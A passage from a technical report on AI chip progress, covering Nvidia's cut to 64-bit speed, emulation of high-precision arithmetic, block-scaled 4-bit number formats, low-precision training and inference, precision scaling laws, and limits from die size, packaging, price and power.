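| V100 | 2017 | 7.8 | 16 |
| A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 16 |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 15 |
| B200 | 2024 | 37 | 61 |
| B300 | 2025 | 1.25 | 1,800 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 33 | 121 |

The B300 has about 3% of the B200's 64-bit speed. Nvidia also cut the B300's 8-bit integer speed almost as severely, and raised its 4-bit floating-point speed by half. If the cuts made the increase possible, this was another one-time gain, and a modest one given that the chip lost nearly all its speed in two kinds of arithmetic.

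The loss of 64-bit speed is serious for science. Matsuoka (2026), in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, gives the example of a simple grid calculation of the kind physical simulations repeat many times. The B300's memory could deliver data fast enough for 4 trillion FLOP/s, but its 64-bit units can do only about 1.3 trillion. Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, nevertheless argues that science can largely manage without 64-bit hardware.

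One way is to do most of the work in low precision and then correct it. To solve a large system of equations, Ax = b, a program proceeds like this:

1. It does the expensive part, breaking the matrix A into simpler factors, with 16-bit numbers, and uses the factors to get a rough solution.
2. It calculates in 64 bits how far the rough solution misses b.
3. It uses the 16-bit factors again to estimate a correction, which takes little extra work.
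4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the error is as small as a 64-bit calculation would give.

On an A100, Dongarra and colleagues found this to be 4.4 times as fast and 5.8 times as energy-efficient as working in 64 bits throughout. On the H200, which has better 64-bit units, it was 2.9 times as fast.

The other way is to build long multiplications out of short ones. In the Ozaki scheme, a program splits each 64-bit number into several short pieces, multiplies the matrices of pieces on the fast low-precision units, and adds up the results. With seven 8-bit pieces per number, Dongarra and colleagues ran a standard supercomputing test on a B200 at twice the speed it reaches with its built-in 64-bit arithmetic. A newer variant divides the numbers by a set of small numbers, multiplies the remainders, and reconstructs the full product from the results. In Matsuoka's model, this variant replaces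 each 64-bit multiplication with 37 multiplications of 8-bit numbers. That still saves time on Rubin, where 8-bit arithmetic is about 530 times as fast as 64-bit.

Nvidia added this kind of emulation to its standard matrix library in October 2025 and quotes 200 trillion FLOP/s for it on Rubin, six times the built-in speed. The upper limit in Matsuoka's model is 473 trillion, and he suspects that the overhead of splitting the numbers explains the difference.

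Emulation works best for large, dense matrix multiplications. Matrices of mostly zeros involve too little arithmetic per number to justify splitting the numbers. The three-dimensional Fourier transform, which many simulations use, would take 63 to 87 milliseconds on a B300 for a grid of 1,024 points in each direction, according to Matsuoka's analysis, although the chip's memory is fast enough for 13 milliseconds. TechBriefly (2026) reports that AMD has also expressed doubts about emulation in real applications. AMD has a commercial interest, since *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* puts its best GPU of 2025 at 63 times the speed of the B300 in 64-bit arithmetic. Some large laboratories have accepted Nvidia's approach anyway. Nvidia (2026) lists the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, the US National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center and Los Alamos National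 Laboratory as buyers of Rubin supercomputers.

### How a group of numbers can share a scale

FP4 can represent only eight sizes of number: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. A neural network's weights are often far smaller than 0.5, so FP4 on its own would round most of them to zero.

Block scaling solves this by giving each small group of numbers a shared scale factor. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023) sets out an industry standard from seven companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. In its 4-bit version, MXFP4, each block of 32 neighbouring numbers shares an 8-bit scale that is always a power of two.

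Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.052 and another is 0.024. The standard's rule gives a scale of 2^−7, or about 0.0078. Dividing by the scale turns 0.024 into 3.07, which rounds to 3, and the chip reads it back as 3 × 0.0078 = 0.0234. The largest weight becomes 6.66, which exceeds FP4's maximum of 6, so the chip stores 6 and reads back 0.047. Doubling the scale would avoid this, but the largest weight would then become 3.33, and the block would never use the values 4 and 6.

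NVFP4, Nvidia's own format, reduces this problem. Its scales are 8-bit floating-point numbers with three fraction bits, so they can bring the largest number in a block close to 6. Its blocks have only 16 numbers, so one unusually large number is less likely to force a coarse scale on many small ones. Because these scales cover a narrower range than MXFP4's powers of two, NVFP4 adds one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix.

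Scaling takes little extra arithmetic. For two blocks A and B with scales x_A and x_B, the sum of the products is

x_A × x_B × (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_k b_k)

where k is the number of elements in a block. The chip multiplies and adds the short numbers first and applies the scales once at the end. In circuits designed for *M2XFP* (2026), a unit for NVFP4 was only 2.3% larger than one for MXFP4.

The scales do take up memory. A block of k numbers with d bits each and a w-bit scale needs w + kd bits, so the true length of each number is d + w/k:

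| Format | Numbers per block | Bits per block | True bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP8 | 32 | 8 + 32 × 8 = 264 | 8.25 |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 8 + 32 × 4 = 136 | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 8 + 16 × 4 = 72 | 4.5 |

NVFP4's extra scale for the whole matrix is negligible, at 0.00003 bits per number in a matrix of a million weights.

Going from FP16 to NVFP4 therefore cuts memory use by a factor of 3.6 instead of 4. The saving matters most when a chip generates text for a single user, because reading the weights then limits its speed. Storing Llama 3.1 8B in 4.5 gigabytes instead of 16 would raise the limit for Google's Ironwood from 460 tokens a second to about 1,600. Even chips without 4-bit arithmetic can benefit, if they can convert the weights to a longer format quickly enough after reading them.

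### How many halvings are left

Numbers can shrink from 8 bits to 4, 2 and then 1. Each halving usually doubles a chip's speed, so all three together would make chips eight times as fast. Nvidia already sells chips that use 4-bit numbers, so the remaining halvings would make chips at most four times as fast as current hardware.

Even a factor of 4 is probably too optimistic. An FP4 multiplier forms only four one-bit products, so simplifying it further would save little. If adding up the products takes 65% of a unit's area, as in one of the designs by Wong and colleagues, only about 1.5 times as many units would fit even if multiplication took no area. Scale factors also take up a larger share of memory as the numbers shrink. One 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers adds half a bit to each, so going from 4 bits to 1 reduces the memory per number from 4.5 bits to 1.5, a factor of 3.

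On Nvidia's chips, in-between lengths such as 6 bits have not made calculations faster so far. Blackwell's tensor cores run 6-bit numbers at the same rate as 8-bit ones, according to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), so the shorter format saves only memory.

Designers can still reduce the chip area and energy that arithmetic needs without shortening the inputs. Wong and colleagues studied grids that work like the one in Google's TPU. Running totals are small in the early rows, so those rows can use shorter adders. This cut the grid's area by up to 39% and its energy by up to 36%, and the language models they tested predicted text almost as well as before. With a 39% reduction, about 1.6 times as many units fit in the same area.

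Integers are another option. In the model by Chen and colleagues, a 4-bit integer unit with block scaling takes 30% less area than the floating-point version. Dally has proposed storing the logarithm of each number, which turns multiplication into addition. With four bits for a positive number, the largest rounding error is 9% for the logarithmic format, 13% for a floating-point format and 33% for integers. But adding logarithmic numbers is hard because the chip has to convert them first, and addition already takes more resources than multiplication at four bits. Switching to either format would also be a one-time gain.

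If engineers gained the full factor of 4 over the next ten years, it would add about 15% a year to the growth of peak speed. The full gain would require models to work with 1-bit numbers, which have only two possible values, such as −1 and +1.

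## How few bits can a large model be trained and run with?

Four bits is close to the practical minimum for training. Nvidia has trained a model with 550 billion weights mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. Moving from 8 bits to 4 doubles the speed of the arithmetic, but the overall gain is much smaller. Running a trained model can take fewer bits than training it, and some models work with weights that have only three possible values.

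### What goes wrong with short numbers

Training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. At each step, the program calculates a gradient for every weight and uses it to set how far that weight moves. Low-precision numbers interfere with this in several ways.

Small gradients can round to zero in FP16. The smallest positive number it can store is about 0.00000006, so a gradient of 0.00000001 becomes zero. Loss scaling prevents this by multiplying the loss by a constant, such as 1,024, before the program calculates the gradients. Every gradient grows by the same factor, so 0.00000001 becomes about 0.00001, which FP16 can store. The program then divides the gradients by 1,024 in FP32 before it changes the weights.

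Small changes to a weight can also disappear in rounding. Just above 1, FP16 numbers are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 gives 1 again. Ten thousand such updates should double the weight, but they leave it unchanged. Training programs therefore keep a master copy of the weights in 32 bits, apply the updates to that copy, and make a new lower-precision copy for the multiplications. Programs that train in 4 bits usually still do this.

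Long sums lose small terms in the same way. Counting by ones in BF16 stops at 256, because the next available number is 258 and 257 rounds back down. Matrix units avoid this by keeping running totals in a longer format, but other sums need the same precaution. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that engineers training the 550-billion-weight model switched one sum of gradients from FP32 to BF16 to speed up communication between chips. Two auxiliary parts of the model added only small terms to that sum, and BF16 rounded most of them away. After about 8 trillion tokens, the loss began to climb. The engineers went back to an earlier copy of the model and restored FP32, and the problem went away.

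Outliers are harder to deal with. Even with block scaling, one very large number can make the others in its block round to zero. A rotation spreads the outlier out before rounding, by multiplying the numbers by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1 times a constant. With a 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix, the numbers 8, 0, 0, 0 become 4, 4, 4, 4. The rotation does not change the final result if the program applies it to both matrices in a multiplication:

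(A × H) × (Hᵀ × B) = A × B

where Hᵀ is the transpose of H, which undoes the rotation. The chip rounds the two rotated matrices, which have fewer extreme values. Programs usually flip some signs at random as well, so that regular patterns in the data don't line up with the matrix.

Finally, rounding to the nearest value can push gradients in the same direction thousands of times in a row. FP4 has to store 2.3 as either 2 or 3, and ordinary rounding always picks 2. Stochastic rounding picks 3 30% of the time and 2 the other 70%, so the average is correct, but individual errors tend to be larger. *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026) measured a mean squared error 2.6 times as large as with ordinary rounding in the NVFP4 format. The paper's alternative rotates the numbers, rounds each to the nearest value, and then corrects the size of each block by adjusting its scale factor,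 which is the only part that needs random rounding. This also gets the average right, with an error only 4% larger than with ordinary rounding.

### From 32 bits to 8

Micikevicius and colleagues combined the first three remedies in *Mixed Precision Training* (2017). They multiplied in FP16, scaled the loss, and kept master weights and sums in FP32. Their networks matched ones trained entirely in FP32. BF16's wider range later made loss scaling largely unnecessary.

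In 2022, Nvidia, Arm and Intel proposed the two FP8 formats. The Chinese company DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the matrix multiplications in training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights that it released in December 2024. DeepSeek gave every square of 128 × 128 weights its own scale factor, so an outlier could only affect the weights in its own square. In September 2025, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* described 8-bit training as widely adopted.

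### Training in 4 bits

The early results with 4-bit training came from short runs. *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* (2025) trained models with up to 13 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and ended with losses close to those of BF16. Nvidia's NVFP4 paper trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens, a hundred times as many. The model's loss stayed within 1% of that of an FP8 run for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it.

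Nvidia's method combines four measures:

- About 16% of the model's linear layers (the ones that multiply by a weight matrix) stay in BF16, most of them at the end of the network.
- Rotations apply only to the multiplications that produce the gradients of the weights.
- Weights share scale factors in squares of 16 × 16. With blocks that run along rows, the chip would round the same weight differently when it multiplies by the transposed matrix.
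- Gradients get stochastic rounding, while weights and activations (the values passing forward through the network) get ordinary rounding.

Removing any of the four remedies made the 12-billion-weight model worse. When Nvidia used 4 bits for every linear layer of its test models, training diverged, meaning the loss rose instead of falling. The remedies can also do harm when applied in the wrong place. In a smaller model, stochastic rounding of weights or activations made training diverge, and rotating the numbers in the forward pass raised the loss.

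*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) measured similar effects one at a time. With all its remedies, including a new one for outliers, the loss was 0.59% above BF16. The gap was 0.66% without stochastic rounding, 0.73% without rotations, 0.75% without square blocks, and 0.91% with the last four layers also in 4 bits.

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), by Nvidia researchers and the group behind Quartet II, later compared these methods in longer runs. Its combined method replaced the square blocks with finer ones, applied rotations to more of the multiplications, and used Quartet II's rounding for gradients. This cut the loss gap by 0.24 percentage points on a model with 8 billion weights and by 0.36 points on one with 30 billion. The 8-billion-weight model still diverged after about 300 billion tokens when every layer was in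 4 bits.

Many studies stop before the point at which that failure appeared, so they could have missed a similar one. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) uses 4 bits in more of the training process than Nvidia did, adding attention and the optimizer, which keeps running averages of the gradients. Its largest run used 64 billion tokens, too few to rule out a later divergence. *TetraJet-v2* reports halving the gap between earlier 4-bit methods and BF16, but on models with at most 370 million weights.

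| Source | Weights | Tokens | Format | Loss gap | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | just over 1.5% | FP8 |
| Same paper | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | 1.5% | BF16 |
| Same paper | 8 billion | 1 trillion | MXFP4 | 2.5% | BF16 |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | FP4 | 0.84% | BF16 |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | under 1.2% | BF16 |
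| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, 3 billion used per token | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | under 0.81% | BF16 |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, 55 billion used per token | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | under 0.4% (estimate) | BF16 |

### Released models trained in 4 bits

According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), Nvidia has trained two large released models in NVFP4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the 120-billion-weight Nemotron 3 Super. Nvidia calls Ultra the largest demonstration of stable NVFP4 training that it knows of. It kept the last 15% of Ultra's layers in higher precision, along with the attention projections, the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers) and several other parts.

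Ultra's loss gap of under 0.4% is less certain than the gaps for the smaller models, because Nvidia did not train a second 550-billion-weight model in BF16 for comparison. Instead, it took copies of the 4-bit model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each for another 74 billion tokens in BF16. The loss fell by about 0.3% in the first two cases. The true gap could be larger, because a short period of BF16 training may not reverse all the effects of training on trillions of tokens in 4 bits.

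We can learn little from the third copy, because both it and the original run diverged at around 16 trillion tokens. Nvidia never found the cause, although the copy's divergence in BF16 suggests that 4-bit arithmetic wasn't directly to blame. Nvidia resumed training from about 15 trillion tokens and began lowering the learning rate (the size of each update) early. In its 12-billion-weight model, the gap had widened during this last phase, which the Ultra comparison doesn't appear to cover.

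Benchmark scores suggest that 4-bit training does little harm. The 12-billion-weight model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the FP8 version. It did slightly better in mathematics but worse in programming (56.7% against 59.5%). But benchmarks measure differences of this size poorly. When Agrusa and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-weight model three times the same way, its MMLU-Pro scores varied by almost 10%. Average loss can also hide uneven damage. According to *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), 4-bit training slows the learning of rare facts.

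### How much time 4-bit training saves

The best published measurements of speed come from the first Quartet paper. Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, wrote programs for MXFP4 training on an RTX 5090, a gaming card with Blackwell's 4-bit units. For a single block of a Transformer, they reached these speeds:

| | Relative to FP8 | Relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | up to 2.4 times | up to 4 times |
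| Backward pass | up to 1.6 times | up to 2.3 times |
| Training overall | up to 1.8 times | up to 2.6 times |

The backward pass speeds up less and takes about two-thirds of the arithmetic, which limits the overall speedup. Complete training runs usually speed up even less, because they also spend time on communication and on work that stays in longer formats. Castro and colleagues cite an earlier 4-bit integer method that made individual multiplications 2.2 times as fast as in 16 bits, compared with 4 times in theory, but made whole training runs at most 35% faster.

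Nvidia's paper on the 12-billion-weight model gives peak speeds for the chips but no measured training time. The layers that stayed in BF16 put a limit on the gain. If 84% of the arithmetic runs in 4 bits and 16% in BF16 on a B200, where each halving of the bits doubles the speed, the time relative to an all-FP8 run is

0.84 / 2 + 0.16 × 2 = 0.74

so training is at most 1.35 times as fast. Keeping the sensitive layers in FP8 instead would raise this to 1.72, which Nvidia considers possible but did not do for this model. The B300, with its faster 4-bit units, would reach 1.67 even with BF16 layers.

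Making up for the higher loss also takes more computing time. When Nvidia trained its 8-billion-weight model in both 4-bit formats, MXFP4's loss ended one percentage point further from BF16's than NVFP4's did, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. At that rate, making up a gap of 1.5% would take nearly 60% more tokens, which would cancel the 1.35-fold speed-up on a B200 and leave little of the 1.72-fold one. A gap of 0.4% would take about 13% more tokens, and probably more than that for Ultra, because loss falls more slowly late in a long run.

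Nvidia closed most of the gap by switching the forward pass to BF16 for the last 18% of training. This reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5% and affected only about 6% of all the arithmetic. Switching the backward pass as well closed the gap completely, but on a B200 the last 18% would then take so long that the whole run would be barely faster than one in FP8.

### A scaling law for precision

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, looked for a general rule about how much quality a model loses when its numbers get shorter. They trained 465 small language models with different numbers of bits and found that removing bits has much the same effect as removing weights. Their law predicts the loss L as

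L = A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

where D is the number of training tokens and A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to the data. N_eff is the effective number of weights. If a model has N weights and uses P bits throughout, then approximately

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The cube is there because the weights, the activations and the stored values used in attention each contribute one factor. In the full version each has its own γ and a small offset. With the fitted constants, a model keeps 99% of its effective weights at 16 bits, 83% at 8 bits and only 19% at 4 bits.

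Kumar and colleagues assume that the cost of training is proportional to N × D × P (weights × tokens × bits), so halving the bits halves the cost. On that assumption, training a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens in 8 bits costs the same as training a 2-billion-weight model on the same data in 4 bits.

- At 8 bits, the 1 billion weights are worth 0.83 billion.
- At 4 bits, the 2 billion weights are worth 2 × 0.19 = 0.38 billion.

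The 4-bit model has twice as many weights as the 8-bit model, but each is worth less than half as much, so the company would have done better to stay at 8 bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 was worthwhile because it doubled the number of weights the company could use and reduced the value of each by only about a sixth.

Because α and β are equal in this fit, the quantity that matters is the effective number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. Halving the bits therefore helps only if each weight stays more than half as effective. Under this law, the best precision for training is 7 to 8 bits, whatever the compute budget. Below 4 bits, models would have to be more than four times as large to compensate.

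### What later work changed

Castro and colleagues kept the idea of effective weights and added a similar factor for data. Rounding in the forward pass makes a model act as if it had fewer weights, and rounding in the backward pass makes it act as if it had seen fewer tokens. With Quartet's MXFP4 training, the effective number of weights is 64% of what it would be with FP8, and the effective number of tokens is 94%. The 4-bit model in the example would perform like one with 1.28 billion weights trained on 18.8 billion tokens, which is better than the 8-bit model.

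The number of bits is the same in both estimates, so the difference has to come from how the numbers are rounded. Kumar and colleagues used simple integer rounding with one scale factor for a whole matrix of activations. Quartet uses rotations and blocks of 32 numbers. Castro and colleagues also fitted their law to older 4-bit methods, and the best of these kept 50% of the value of the weights but only 15% of the value of the data. A scaling law for precision therefore describes a particular training method as much as a number of bits.

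Multiplying the speed-up by the share of value that remains gives a rough figure for what each halving is worth, if weights and data count equally:

| Step | Speed-up | Value kept | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 8 bits, Kumar and colleagues | 2 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| 8 to 4 bits, Kumar and colleagues | 2 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 8 to 4 bits, Castro and colleagues, speed in theory | 2 | 0.64 × 0.94 = 0.60 | 1.20 |
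| 8 to 4 bits, Castro and colleagues, best measured speed | 1.8 | 0.60 | 1.08 |

Even on the favourable estimate, going from 8 to 4 bits is worth about 10% to 20% more computing, rather than 100%. Castro and colleagues fitted these values to models with 30 million weights and to MXFP4, the weaker of the two formats. NVFP4 with the latest rounding methods should do better. The case for 4 bits is also stronger if the cost of running the model matters more than that of training it, because a company then mainly wants as many effective weights as possible for a given running cost.

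*QuEST* (2025) likewise moved the best precision down to about 4 bits. It trained models stably even with 1-bit weights and activations, but 4 bits did slightly better than 3 and clearly better than any higher precision. QuEST shortens numbers only in the forward pass, which is about a third of the arithmetic in training, so even if the forward pass took no time, training would be only 1.5 times as fast.

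Kumar and colleagues' law implies that the best number of bits for a model of fixed size rises slowly as the model sees more data. This prediction remains open. When Agrusa and colleagues trained with every layer in 4 bits, the loss gap grew throughout training. But in Nvidia's comparison for Ultra, which kept its sensitive layers in higher precision, the gap was almost the same after 10 trillion tokens as after 5 trillion.

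### Running a finished model

Inference avoids most of these problems because it has no gradients to round to zero and no small updates to add up. A rounding error in a weight also stays the same size however often people use the model. Developers can also use fewer bits for the weights alone and keep the activations in a longer format.

Many companies now release models with 4-bit weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss models of 2025 store most of their weights in MXFP4, and Nvidia offers Nemotron 3 Super in NVFP4. Nemotron 3 Ultra comes in both BF16 and NVFP4, so its scores show how the shorter format affects accuracy. The NVFP4 version scored 1.9 to 2.5 percentage points lower on three tests of programming and command-line work. On six other tests, the scores differed by at most 1.2 points, sometimes in favour of NVFP4.

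Shortening the weights after training works less well for models that have trained for a long time. Kumar and colleagues describe the added loss as

added loss = C × (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−P/0.59)

where P is the number of bits per weight after shortening and C is a constant. Doubling the training data raises the added loss by about 42%, while doubling the number of weights lowers it by about 21%. Each bit removed multiplies it by more than five. At some point, further training does more harm through rounding than it does good, and the compressed model gets worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model packs more information into its weights as it trains, so the same rounding error destroys more.

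They observed this with three compression methods. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) reports that Ouyang and colleagues (2024) independently found the same pattern. The pattern matters most for small models, because developers often train these far beyond the point that would minimise training cost, so that they are cheap to run. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per weight, while Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained on only 36. In models trained on well over 1,000 tokens per weight, Kumar and colleagues expect noticeable damage at about 5 bits and severe damage below that. But the models they compressed had at most 220 million weights, so the exact threshold for large models is uncertain.

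Developers can avoid much of the damage by rounding the weights during training, so that the model learns to work with the rounded values. BitNet, a design from Microsoft researchers, takes this furthest. In its 2024 version, every weight in the main matrices is −1, 0 or +1. Each weight therefore carries up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Five weights fit into one 8-bit byte, because they have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations and a byte has 256 possible values. Multiplying a number by one of these weights only requires adding it, subtracting it or skipping it.

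Kumar and colleagues consider BitNet consistent with their law, because weights tolerate rounding better than activations do. In their experiments, training proceeded normally with 3-bit weights but often diverged with 3-bit activations. They also point out that BitNet uses an unusual network design and training schedule to stay stable. Newer work on weights with so few bits, including *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), still models precision as a change in the effective number of weights.

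BitNet doesn't reduce the computing resources needed for training. Its activations use 8 bits, and current matrix units need both inputs in a format they support, so a GPU has to convert the weights to a format with more bits before multiplying. The master weights also stay in high precision until training ends.

### How many halvings are usable

Neither of the two halvings left after 4 bits, to 2 bits and then to 1, looks usable for training at present. Large 4-bit runs still need some layers in longer formats, and no one has demonstrated a method for running the backward pass below 4 bits at that scale. QuEST's results suggest that even a perfectly stable method below 4 bits would lose more in quality than it gained in speed. Companies that still train in 8 bits can gain by moving to 4, but the gain is probably closer to 1.2-fold than to the twofold increase in peak speed.

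For inference, halving the bits per weight once more seems realistic if developers train their models for it. Going from NVFP4's 4.5 bits per weight to BitNet's 1.6 would cut the memory for weights by a factor of 2.8 and could speed up text generation for a single user by as much. Going to a single bit would save at most another factor of 1.6. These savings reduce memory traffic, but doubling the speed of arithmetic would require shrinking the activations as well.

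A fourfold increase in peak training speed from halving the length of numbers twice more, or about 15% a year over a decade, is therefore unrealistic. If training doesn't work below 4 bits, shorter numbers will not raise its peak speed any further, except where designers make 4-bit units faster at the expense of other formats, as Nvidia did with the B300.

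## How much growth came from larger, hotter and more expensive chips?

Nvidia's best chip of 2026 is about 112 times as fast as its best chip of 2020, with each chip using the shortest floating-point format it supports. Shorter numbers account for a factor of about 9 and a second die for about 2. Better transistors and design account for the remaining factor of 6.6, but the newer chip also uses up to six times as much power, so efficiency improved much less than speed.

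### How large a die can get

A chip maker prints circuits by shining light through a patterned plate, called a mask or reticle, onto a wafer of silicon. The machine exposes one rectangle, moves the wafer and exposes the next. The largest rectangle it can expose measures 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², and an ordinary die can't be larger than that. (Cerebras gets around the limit by wiring neighbouring rectangles together and using most of a wafer as one chip.)

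Nvidia reached the limit on die size in 2017. According to its specifications, the V100 of that year measures 815 mm², a third more than the 610 mm² of the 2016 P100. The A100 and H100 are about the same size as the V100, so larger dies have added no further growth.

Large dies also waste silicon. If defects fall on a wafer at random, with D of them per square centimetre, the share of dies with no defect is

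e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of a die. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of 8 cm² dies would be flawless, but only 20% of 16 cm² dies. Chip makers rescue many faulty dies by including spare parts. Nvidia's Vera CPU, for example, has 91 cores on the die and uses 88, according to Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Even so, two medium-sized dies are cheaper to make than one of twice the size.

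### Several dies in one package

The B200 has two dies, each near the size limit, joined by a fast link, and programs can treat them as one GPU. Earlier Nvidia products such as the K80 also had two GPUs on one board, but *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* notes that these communicated through a relatively slow switch.

A second die doubles the arithmetic a chip can do, but it also doubles the silicon Nvidia has to buy, so speed per unit of silicon area stays the same. A customer could get the same result from two single-die chips, apart from the fast link between the dies.

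Customers got the second die at a discount. Epoch AI uses a price of $30,000 for an H100 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Its figures for performance per dollar imply about $37,000 for a GB200, so buyers paid roughly 25% to 45% more for twice the silicon. Nvidia could afford the discount because its chips sell for several times what they cost to make.

Adding more dies has already proved difficult. In 2025, Nvidia announced that Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, would have four large dies. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relays a report that the package would have covered 7.5 to 8 times the area of one exposure, and that many packages would have been faulty. By June 2026, Nvidia had reportedly dropped the four-die version over manufacturing concerns (Shilov, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*,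 2026). With two dies, each package would do about half as much arithmetic as planned.

Packages could in principle become much larger. Intel has shown a 240 by 240 mm test package with room for about 67 exposures. SemiAnalysis saw the sample at a conference and describes it as severely warped.

Nvidia plans to stack GPU dies on top of one another in Feynman, its generation for 2028, according to heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM*. Stacking saves space in the package and shortens the connections between dies, but it doesn't make the silicon cheaper, and it leaves less surface for cooling each die.

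### Racks sold as one machine

Nvidia used to sell most of its datacenter GPUs in servers of eight. Since the Blackwell generation, most have gone into racks of 72, with enough bandwidth between the GPUs that Nvidia presents the rack as a single computer. The Rubin version of the rack also contains 36 CPUs and 36 switch chips.

Nvidia gives the rack's peak speed with 4-bit numbers as 2.52 million trillion FLOP/s, exactly 72 times the speed of one GPU. The rack therefore adds no peak computing speed beyond that of its GPUs. It does improve communication between them, which matters because a large model has to be spread over many chips that constantly exchange results. Less waiting for these exchanges lets the GPUs run closer to their peak speed, which is a real but limited gain.

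Manufacturers are also combining racks into larger systems. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes a 40-rack system that Nvidia advertises at 60 million trillion FLOP/s. Such a figure is higher than the speed of an older eight-GPU server mostly because the system has more chips.

Copper cables can carry signals at these rates only over short distances, which limits how many GPUs fit into one tightly connected group. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, expect Nvidia to link racks with optical connections, first in a small-volume system of 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs and then in a Feynman system of 1,152. They wrote this before *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) reported in July 2026 that problems with a large circuit board had delayed the next rack, which holds 144 GPUs, by about a year. Nvidia replied that its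 roadmap was intact, but its chief executive did not address the reported delay, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026).

### Growth per dollar and per watt

The MIT researchers fitted trends to the price and power of Nvidia's GPUs as well as their speed. Dividing one growth factor by another gives the growth of the ratio. For the best GPU of each year, 16-bit speed grew by a factor of 1.687 a year and the launch price by 1.227, so speed per dollar grew by

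1.687 / 1.227 = 1.375

or about 37% a year.

| Yearly growth, 2007–2025 | Best GPU of each year | All datacenter GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 69% | 62% |
| Launch price | 22.7% | 14.8% |
| Power | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| Memory bandwidth | 30% | 23% |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 37% | 41% |
| 16-bit speed per watt | 55% | 55% |

Over ten years at the rates in the left-hand column, a chip would become 187 times as fast and 7.7 times as expensive, so a dollar would buy 24 times as much speed. On a logarithmic scale, which suits growth rates, the rise in price is about two-fifths of the rise in speed. The prices are not adjusted for inflation, which accounts for a small part of their growth.

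Epoch AI adjusts for inflation and reaches a similar result. It finds that a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as a P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast, which is 37 times the speed per dollar, including the benefit of 4-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, speed per dollar rose about 24-fold, or 42% a year over nine years.

The long-run trend in chip power understates recent growth. The top chip drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 in 2025, but most of the increase came near the end of that period. For years Nvidia designed its GPUs as standard expansion cards, which can draw only about 300 watts, and 60 of the 102 GPUs in the MIT data use between 200 and 300. Power then grew by about 34% a year, from 400 watts with the A100 in 2020 to as much as 2,300 with the upcoming Rubin.

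Higher power brings diminishing returns. According to Chu and colleagues, Rubin has two standard power settings, 1,800 and 2,300 watts. The higher one increases the whole rack's power by 20% but its speed by much less. Several large buyers have run earlier GPUs below their maximum power for this reason.

Watts per chip have no fixed limit in sight, because liquid cooling can remove far more heat than fans can, but a datacenter has a fixed supply of electricity. Nvidia's specifications list 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt datacenter, or 2,500 watts per GPU including its share of the datacenter's other power use. If a new chip is twice as fast but draws twice the power, the same datacenter can run only half as many, and its total computing speed stays the same.

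### From the A100 to Feynman

The following table gives speeds for dense matrix multiplication (without skipping zeros) in trillions of FLOP/s. The A100 and H100 figures are from Nvidia's specifications. The A100 can calculate with 8-bit and 4-bit integers, but it has no 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point format.

| Chip | Process | Silicon | Transistors | Power | Price | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
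| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 826 mm² | 54 billion | 400 W | about $12,000 | 312 | – | – |
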